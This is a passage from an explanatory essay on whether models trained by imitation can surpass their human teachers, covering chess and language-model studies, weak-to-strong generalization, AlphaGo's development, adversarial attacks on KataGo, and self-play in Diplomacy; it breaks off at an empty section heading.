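A perfect imitator would have matched the players it learned from, even at a temperature of 1. Strong players look ahead before they move, but Allie didn't, which was probably its main weakness as an imitator. When Zhang and colleagues let it look ahead in a limited way, using its own predictions of who would win, its rating reached 2528.

Two studies from 2026 found the same difficulty. Frisoni and colleagues trained separate networks on the games of ten leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, whose games had an average rating of 2817. The networks always played their top choice, and they scored only around 60% against the weakest level of Stockfish. The test was strict because a single illegal move lost the game, but a grandmaster would win nearly every game. Frisoni and colleagues also argue that training one network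 on many players' games suppresses rare but effective ideas.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network of 210 million parameters on more than a billion games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It reached 1837 on a scale built into Stockfish. The players' ratings are on Lichess's scale, which is different, so the score doesn't show whether the network surpassed the players it learned from. After further training on games in which both players were rated at least 2200, the network reached 1890 on the Stockfish scale, a gain of about 50 points from raising the minimum rating by 400.

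### Copying moves or learning their value

A network without search can play much better than this if it learns from something better than human moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games, ignored the moves the players chose, and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains about 15 billion evaluations. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict them and played whichever move it rated highest. Against people on Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, though the very best players are rated around 3000.

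The team also used small models with 9 million parameters to compare three things a network could learn from Stockfish. The table shows rating advantages over the model that copied Stockfish's moves.

| What the model learned to predict | Puzzles solved | Rating advantage, same games | Rating advantage, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each legal move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
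| The value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| The move Stockfish chose | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so evaluating all of them produces far more training examples from the same games. When all three models were trained on the same number of examples, the two that learned values were about equally strong, and both were still roughly 250 points better than the copier. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a chosen move contains less information than an evaluation. It does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost the queen. They suspect that copying would do almost as well if the model were trained on how strongly Stockfish preferred each move.

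All three models learned from Stockfish, so comparing them doesn't test human data against engine data. The comparison shows that copying decisions can be an inefficient way to learn, even from an excellent teacher. Copying human games has the same problem, because a game record includes only the move played in each position. In common positions, though, the choices of many players give some idea of how the moves compare.

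The large ChessBench model did not surpass its teacher either. In games against other programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Denoising probably couldn't help much, because most of Stockfish's mistakes come from the limits of its search rather than from random slips.

### Mistakes that players share

A low temperature cannot help when a model's top choice is a blunder, but the model may still have learned enough to avoid the blunder. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, a single network that predicts moves for any player rating it is given. They collected more than a million positions where the model's top choice was a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher settings.

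The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player rating Maia-2 was set to imitate. So even when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook a threat, the network still represents that threat internally.

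Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's final layer to choose the best move, using a separate copy for each concept. In new positions, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, a much larger improvement than a low temperature gave ChessFormer. But the test used only positions where Maia-2 already found the best move when it imitated stronger players. The retraining made knowledge learned from those players available at the weaker settings, and the experiment doesn't show that the network knew anything they did not. ChessFormer 1000 may have had much less to recover, because its data contained no strong players.

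Denoising also works in text. Zhang and Malach found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately at lower temperatures, though the study didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with simulated writers in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and created 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert. When it always took its top choice, it was right more than 80% of the time.

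This is a bigger improvement than any of the chess models achieved, because the simulation picked each expert's errors independently. The wrong answers were scattered over many names, so a correct answer could win with a fifth of the votes. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. The model would then have to give more weight to the people who know the subject, because adding more people with the same misconception to the training data won't help.

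## Can a model combine knowledge that no single person has?

A majority vote fails when most people share a mistake. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who are mistaken rarely write about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In Cunningham's example, a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. It can do this without working out who is right, because it predicts what usually follows a question about groundwater, and hydrologists wrote most of that text.

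### Who writes about what

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Theorem 2.1 in Abreu and colleagues gives a condition that must hold if a perfect imitator is to beat both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the average reward that expert $a$ earns on question $x$, so the first factor is how much better $a$ is than $b$ at that question. The term $g(a|x)$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the training data came from $a$, so the second factor is how much more $a$ writes about it than $b$ does. The product is positive when the better expert writes more and negative when the worse one does. Its average over the test questions has to be positive.

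Dana and Eli are the puzzle solvers from the argument for a ceiling. Dana finds the best move in 90% of endgames and 50% of middlegames, while Eli finds it in 30% of endgames and 70% of middlegames. Suppose Dana supplies the same share of the endgame answers as Eli does of the middlegame answers.

| Share in own stronger area | Product, endgames | Product, middlegames | Average | Imitator's score |
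|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 76% |

With equal shares the second factor is zero, so the imitator can't beat both players, as Proposition 1 implied. At 60% the condition holds, but the imitator still scores below Dana's 70%. The condition is necessary but not sufficient because the proof adds up the requirements for beating each expert, and the sum can be positive even when one part isn't. In this example, the share must exceed 75% for the imitator to beat Dana.

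Abreu and colleagues tested selection in an invented world like the one in their denoising experiment, with about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A parameter, $\alpha$, controlled how closely the experts kept to their own subjects. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert was as likely to state a fact as to have it right. At 0.8, an expert who knew nothing about a subject still stated one in five of its facts when they came up. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect at both levels of knowledge, and it rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

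Voting probably explains part of this result, since the experts' wrong answers were again random. Suppose 1,000 experts each know 1% of the subjects. About ten of them know any given fact, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ about 198 of the others state it wrongly. The correct answer can still be the most common one because the 198 wrong answers are scattered, but it would be far outnumbered if they all reflected the same misconception. Some subjects in real text have this problem. Cunningham notes that the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and that in 2023 GPT-4 listed the character traits of Virgos as fact.

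Even perfect selection gives only the answer that the best-informed writers would have given. That still lets a model cover far more subjects than one person can. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, to use an example from Abreu and colleagues, and hardly anyone can do all three well. But a model can outperform every expert on average across all subjects without outperforming any of them in their own. In the simulation, an expert who knew 1% of the facts scored lower overall than a model that knew nearly all of them, but could still have matched the model on that 1%.

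### Joining two people's facts

To go beyond the best specialist, a model has to produce something that no specialist knew. One way is to combine what different specialists know, which Cunningham calls interpolation. Suppose a field yields 10 tonnes of wheat with irrigation and fertiliser. One farmer has also seen it yield 7 tonnes without irrigation, and another has seen it yield 6 without fertiliser. Neither knows what it would yield without both. A model that has read both farmers' records can work out that the field loses 3 tonnes without irrigation and 4 without fertiliser, and predict a yield of 3 tonnes without either. This is right only if the two effects add together, as Cunningham's formal model assumes, but they may not in real fields.

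Abreu and colleagues study a similar ability, skill generalization, with two-step questions. In their invented world, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert alone can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. A model that has learned both facts can answer if it recalls the place and then uses it to find the governor.

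A model might instead memorise the two-step answers in its training data, which would not help it answer new questions. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions will eventually stop memorising. Memorising takes one entry for every two-step example, whereas combining facts takes one entry for every single fact plus a fixed amount more for the extra step, so combining is simpler once there are enough examples.

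They tested this with a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and experts who were always right about their own subjects. The training text included 80,000 two-step examples in which a single expert knew both facts, and the test questions joined facts from different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut that ignores the first fact. This is a weak result, given that the model knew nearly all of the single facts and was trained on even more two-step examples than single facts. More varied wording raised the score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60% right. Each written step is then a question that some expert could have answered, so the model can select an expert's answer at each step instead of having to generalize.

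Other studies also find that models are bad at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models as large as GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had just learned, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model recalled single birth years almost perfectly, but only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on two-step versions of the questions. Most of the others scored close to chance. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions in which the entity linking the two facts had appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer trained to predict every token answered almost none of them.

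The best commercial models do better with familiar facts. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones.

Since models can usually write out their reasoning, this weakness probably matters less than the scores suggest. A more serious limitation of these tests is that the question already specifies which facts to join. A scientist with a new idea has had to notice which two facts, among millions, belong together, and none of these experiments tests whether a model can do that.

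### Better assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham lists five ways in which imitation can beat people. Three of them (removing noise, drawing on specialists and interpolating) roughly match the categories of Abreu and colleagues. The fourth is that a model may start with better assumptions than people do, and so find a pattern they missed in the same observations. For example, a model trained on old astronomical records might learn a cycle in the movements of Venus that no astronomer of the time had noticed. Cunningham suggests that the wording of the prompt would then matter. The model should answer as an astronomer of the time would if it is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but it should give the true position if it is completing an observation that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

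This is a good reason to test models on predicted observations as well as direct questions, but it is hypothetical. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people through better assumptions. The nearest evidence comes from studies going back to the 1950s, in which simple statistical formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgement when there were only a few cues to weigh.

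The fifth mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state, as when they judge how persuasive a paragraph is. A model that learns to predict those judgements can search for text that it predicts people will rate highly. Cunningham cites a system that learned to summarise from people's ratings. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair because the human writers had no explicit incentive to meet the raters' criteria. Training on ratings also goes beyond pure imitation.

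### Predicting experiments

Tests on new experiments give better evidence about depth, because the training data contain no expert's answer to copy. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced one such test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". They counted the version whose text a language model predicted better as that model's choice. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists.

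Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. The models showed no sign of having seen the abstracts, and a small model the team trained from scratch on earlier literature also beat the experts. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw the altered sentences without the background and methods, so they weren't just picking out sentences that sounded wrong. The models seem to have learned how neuroscience results usually turn out, though not necessarily by reading as a person would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench.

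The human figure is an average over individuals, so this is Cunningham's weak grade of superhuman performance. Counting only people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item raised accuracy only to 66.2%, but that is also an average, not the best neuroscientist's score.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better in experiments. On 45 pairs of ideas, a system built on GPT-4.1 got 64.4% right. A majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%, and the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, got 60.0%. The system's lead over the best specialists was only two pairs. The original GPT-4.1 did little better than chance on the wider test set. The system improved because the team fine-tuned it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons,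 so it learned from experimental results rather than from experts' guesses.

On harder questions the models' advantage mostly disappears. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which required a number or a written answer. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% on results they thought impossible to predict without running the experiment and about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated a question. On BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the researchers calculated that confidence from the models' probabilities instead of asking the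 models for it.

Those models are about a year old, but newer ones are still far from reliable. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents running on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents had up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor to rank laboratory experiments by their measured outcomes. The best scored 0.478 on the public tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0. On tasks from unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen set-ups did significantly better than random, so they have some predictive ability. But their rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). They seem to share misconceptions, so a vote among them would remove only some of the errors. We also can't tell from these scores whether a good chemist would do better.

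### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also do better than its training labels because of what it already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, including its mistakes. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

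The ceiling is the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct answers. A student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between a teacher's score of 60% and a ceiling of 90%.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no recovery from the weakest teachers. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

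Burns and colleagues point out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have performed no better than the teacher. But the students saw only limited data, and larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. This is probably because large students had already learned much of the task in pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

How much a student recovers also depends on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then found a method that recovered 97%. When the team tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

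These students beat a weak model, which is much easier than beating the best people. Burns and colleagues warn that GPT-4's pretraining text contained human work far above the teacher's level, a problem they call pretraining leakage. A model supervised by the best human experts would have no text by anyone better to learn from, so any skill beyond theirs would have to come from another source.

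## What did Go programs gain and lose by starting from human games?

Go programs gained skill beyond that of human players by learning from the rules, which determine who wins each game. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. In 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, after learning first from human games and then from its own. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far stronger. Several other things also changed between the two programs, so the comparison doesn't prove that human data holds a system back, though people often cite it as proof.

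### How far imitation got AlphaGo

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began by training a 13-layer network to predict human moves. They used about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by strong amateurs ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

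Despite that accuracy, the network was far weaker than a professional. It scored 1517 on the team's rating scale when it played its own predictions, while Fan Hui, the European champion, scored 2908. A lead of 230 points on that scale means winning about 79% of games, and by the same formula Fan Hui would lose to the network about once in 3,000 games. Going by the KGS ranks of other programs in the same tournament, 1517 is roughly 3 or 4 dan, so the network was probably weaker than the people it had learned from. As with the chess imitators, this was probably because it did not look ahead.

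The second step was self-play. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself for a day, with winning as the reward. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

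The third step was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but 160,000 games contain only 160,000 results, which was too few to stop the network from memorising them. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-play network generate more than 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

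Finally, the team added a tree search, which looks ahead along promising lines of play. The search evaluated the positions it reached both with the value network and by playing the game out to the end with a small, fast predictor of human moves.

| What the program used | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1517 |
| Imitation network, search and value network | 2177 |
| Imitation network, search and quick playouts | 2416 |
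| All of these, on one machine | 2890 |
| All of these, on many machines | 3140 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |

The program in the third row used nothing learned from self-play, yet it rated about 900 points above the imitation network and nearly 500 above Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs. Search alone therefore greatly improved on the imitation network's play. The value network, which was learned from self-play, added about 470 points more, bringing AlphaGo to Fan Hui's level. In October 2015 the version running on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0.

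The imitation network worked better inside the search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network beat it head to head. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search benefits from having several good candidates to examine. Some later systems are designed to keep their search close to human play.

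### Learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it a single network that takes a position $s$ and produces both a probability $p$ for each move and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and works down the tree of possible continuations, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the largest

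$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. At first the search favors moves to which the network gave high probability. As the counts grow, the second term shrinks and the search favors moves with a high average value. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there.

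Suppose the network ranks move A above move C, but C is better for a reason that appears only a few moves later. The numbers below are invented.

| | Network's probability | Winning chance found by search | Simulations | Share of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 60% | 45% | 136 | 8.5% |
| Move B | 30% | 40% | 56 | 3.5% |
| Move C | 10% | 62% | 1,408 | 88% |

The last column becomes the training target, written $\pi$. Once the game is over, the rules determine the winner, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

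$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

along with a small penalty that discourages overfitting. The first term corrects the estimate of who will win. The second is the same cross-entropy loss that imitation uses, with the search in the place of the human expert. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates a player better than itself, namely its own network with 1,600 simulations to think. DeepMind (2017) called the program "its own teacher".

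Zhang and Malach's result that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best expert does not cap the network's strength here, because the expert it imitates is its own search, which keeps improving. After training, the network would give C a high probability immediately. The next search can then spend its simulations on what happens after C and find things the previous search had no time to reach. Even at the end of the longest run, the network still had more to learn from the search, since it was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

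A random network can't distinguish good positions from bad ones, but the rules determine who won a finished game, which gives training a correct signal. The network can first learn to judge positions near the end of the game, and the search then uses those judgments to evaluate earlier positions. The search's targets also contain more information than a record of the moves people played, as Stockfish's evaluations did in chess.

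This training loop does not guarantee improvement at every step, because a search that relies on bad evaluations can lead to bad moves. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. The team also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program would sometimes try moves it had rated poorly. With these precautions, learning went smoothly throughout. DeepMind later applied the same loop to mathematical proofs in AlphaProof.

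### The same network, trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games and gave it the same kind of search. This is the most direct comparison of human data with self-play in the AlphaGo work.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

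The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours on DeepMind's hardware. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the results of professional games, but in their table its errors are larger than the self-taught network's.

The network that predicted professionals' moves less accurately played better, as one would expect if its best moves were often ones that people don't play. Its play still had a lot in common with theirs. A network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, and a larger one that trained for 40 days did so slightly more often (51.3%). During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it later came to favor previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about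 ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

The human-trained network imitated strong amateurs, so the comparison does not show how well a network would play after learning from an equally large record of professional games. That network also learned only by imitation, so the comparison does not show whether a program that starts with imitation and continues with self-play ends up any worse than one that uses only self-play.

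### Did human games hold AlphaGo Master back?

AlphaGo Master is the closest thing to a test of how starting from human games affects a Go program. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but began from a network trained on human games.

| Version | Human games in training | Result against people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
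| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. The score is weak evidence about the effect of human data because the network design had also changed. Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on identical self-play games and found that switching to a residual network added over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. These gains add up to most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, although gains measured in one experiment may not carry over exactly to another.

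The larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million of its own games, beat Master 89–11. These two programs were much more alike, but Master also used human-designed input features and quick playouts to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero took only the stones on the board as input and used no playouts. Any of these differences could account for part of the 327-point rating gap. Isolating the effect of the human games would require two training runs that are identical except for the starting network.

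It is not entirely clear how Master used human games. Andy Okun, reporting from the 2017 event in China where AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top player, wrote that David Silver described Master as trained on its predecessors' self-play games. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, Master's training started from human data. Both accounts could be true of different stages of training, and the predecessors had learned from human games anyway.

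Starting from human games may have weakened Master, but it did not keep the program near human level. Master was rated more than 1,100 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and it lost none of its 60 games against top professionals. For the question of whether imitation limits what a system can later achieve, this matters more than Master's 89–11 loss to AlphaGo Zero, because it shows that a program that starts from human games can far surpass the best human players after enough self-play. AlphaGo Zero showed that, in Go, the human games were also unnecessary.

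DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero beat the strongest programs for both games, which had relied on a different kind of search and on rules of thumb specific to each game. The way of learning carried over from game to game, but as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, each game needs its own trained network, and one trained on chess cannot play Go well.

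### What people learned from the programs

Professional players now learn from Go programs, which originally learned from human games. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports that professionals spend hours a day playing against AI and studying its moves, and that many traditional corner sequences have gone out of use. South Korea's Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, trains with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the programs' suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. These figures fit the idea that imitating a better player helps, though a very strong player would agree with the programs more often even without imitating them.

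In July 2026 Shin played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory according to a second report in the *Yangcheng Evening News*. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game after a slight mistake at move 90, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Observers had expected Shin to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). So after ten years of training with AI, the best human player can beat a top program when given two stones and far more time. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had neither advantage when they lost to AlphaGo, and this match gives no evidence that Shin would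 win on even terms.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed new to humans, and chose positions to teach them. Four top grandmasters then improved at solving such positions. The sample was very small, and improving at these positions is not the same as playing better chess. But the result is some evidence that a program trained without human games can find ideas that the best players lack and can learn. AlphaZero's advantage over people may therefore come partly from ideas nobody had thought of, as well as from faster calculation.

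### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A player can beat these programs without being good at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned much as KataGo had, except that its opponent was always a fixed copy of KataGo and it could use KataGo's network to predict replies.

The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team blocked this trick and trained the attacker again. The retrained attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the best human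 players, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

Yet this attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Human experts also learned its trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

The weakness shows how self-improvement can fail. Search corrects the network when looking ahead leads to positions that the network evaluates correctly. If the network misjudges rings wherever they appear, searching further leads to more rings that it also misjudges. Self-play may not expose the error, because the opponent makes the same error and is unlikely to exploit it.

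*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old type was at fault, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They then trained a new attacker against each repaired program. In the table, "simulations" means the number the repaired program ran before each move.

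| Repaired program | Simulations | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some form of ring. The repairs helped. The December 2023 version of KataGo lost 27% of games when it ran 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group that led the work. One attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations won 4% at 4,096. But training on one form of the attack protected poorly against the next, and a different attacker exposed a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely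 remaining cause is self-play against a single opponent that reasons in the same way. They suggest training against a much wider range of opponents.

Later work still treats the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo and notes that ELF OpenGo, another self-taught program, often mishandled ladders even though it had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. The study uses solvers that prove whether a group of stones can survive, so researchers can check a program's judgement against a proven answer. These proofs cover only local problems, not whole games.

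Despite these defeats, Go programs have surpassed people in average strength against ordinary opponents. A professional who plays normally will lose to KataGo nearly every time. But in the worst case the programs do worse than people, who can teach a novice to defend against the ring attack and who find its later variations about as easy to stop as the original.

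## When does staying close to human play make a system stronger?

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games partly because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In games with more players or with partners, a program that learns only by playing against itself can become very good at a way of playing that nobody else uses. Data from human games can prevent this. It can also help in some two-player games by showing a program strategies it would almost never find by trial and error.

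### Why self-play suits two-player games

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody. Two players who both do this are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side.

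Self-play can therefore sensibly aim for an equilibrium. A copy of the program can exploit a weakness in its strategy, and training should then remove that weakness. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds, because a strategy from one is still safe against a strategy from another. Some self-play algorithms provably converge to an equilibrium, given enough time and memory. But a superhuman program can still be far from one, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows.

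With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer a safe choice. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player follows a different one, two of them may end up side by side.

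The same difficulty arises when a program has to cooperate with people. Suppose two allies succeed only if they both attack on the same side, left or right, and people attack on the left 90% of the time. A program that happens to learn to attack on the right in self-play succeeds every time with a copy of itself, but only 10% of the time with a person. More self-play won't help, because the program's score in self-play is already perfect.

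### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to anticipate each other. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't exchange messages, so they can only signal through their moves.

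Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. But a program trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it. The team then trained DORA for the seven-player game and compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program that looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. In the table, one agent plays against six copies of another, and an agent as strong as its opponents would score 14.3%.

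| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Two DORAs that differed only in their random starting point also did badly against each other, which suggests that each run had settled on its own conventions. The strength of six DORAs may not be the only explanation for the first two rows. The agent in the last two rows started from networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play, with a model of human play still proposing its candidate moves. It easily beat the human-like SearchBots but scored far less than an equal share against six DORAs. Whether a program is superhuman at this game therefore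 depends partly on who else is playing.

### A price for leaving human play

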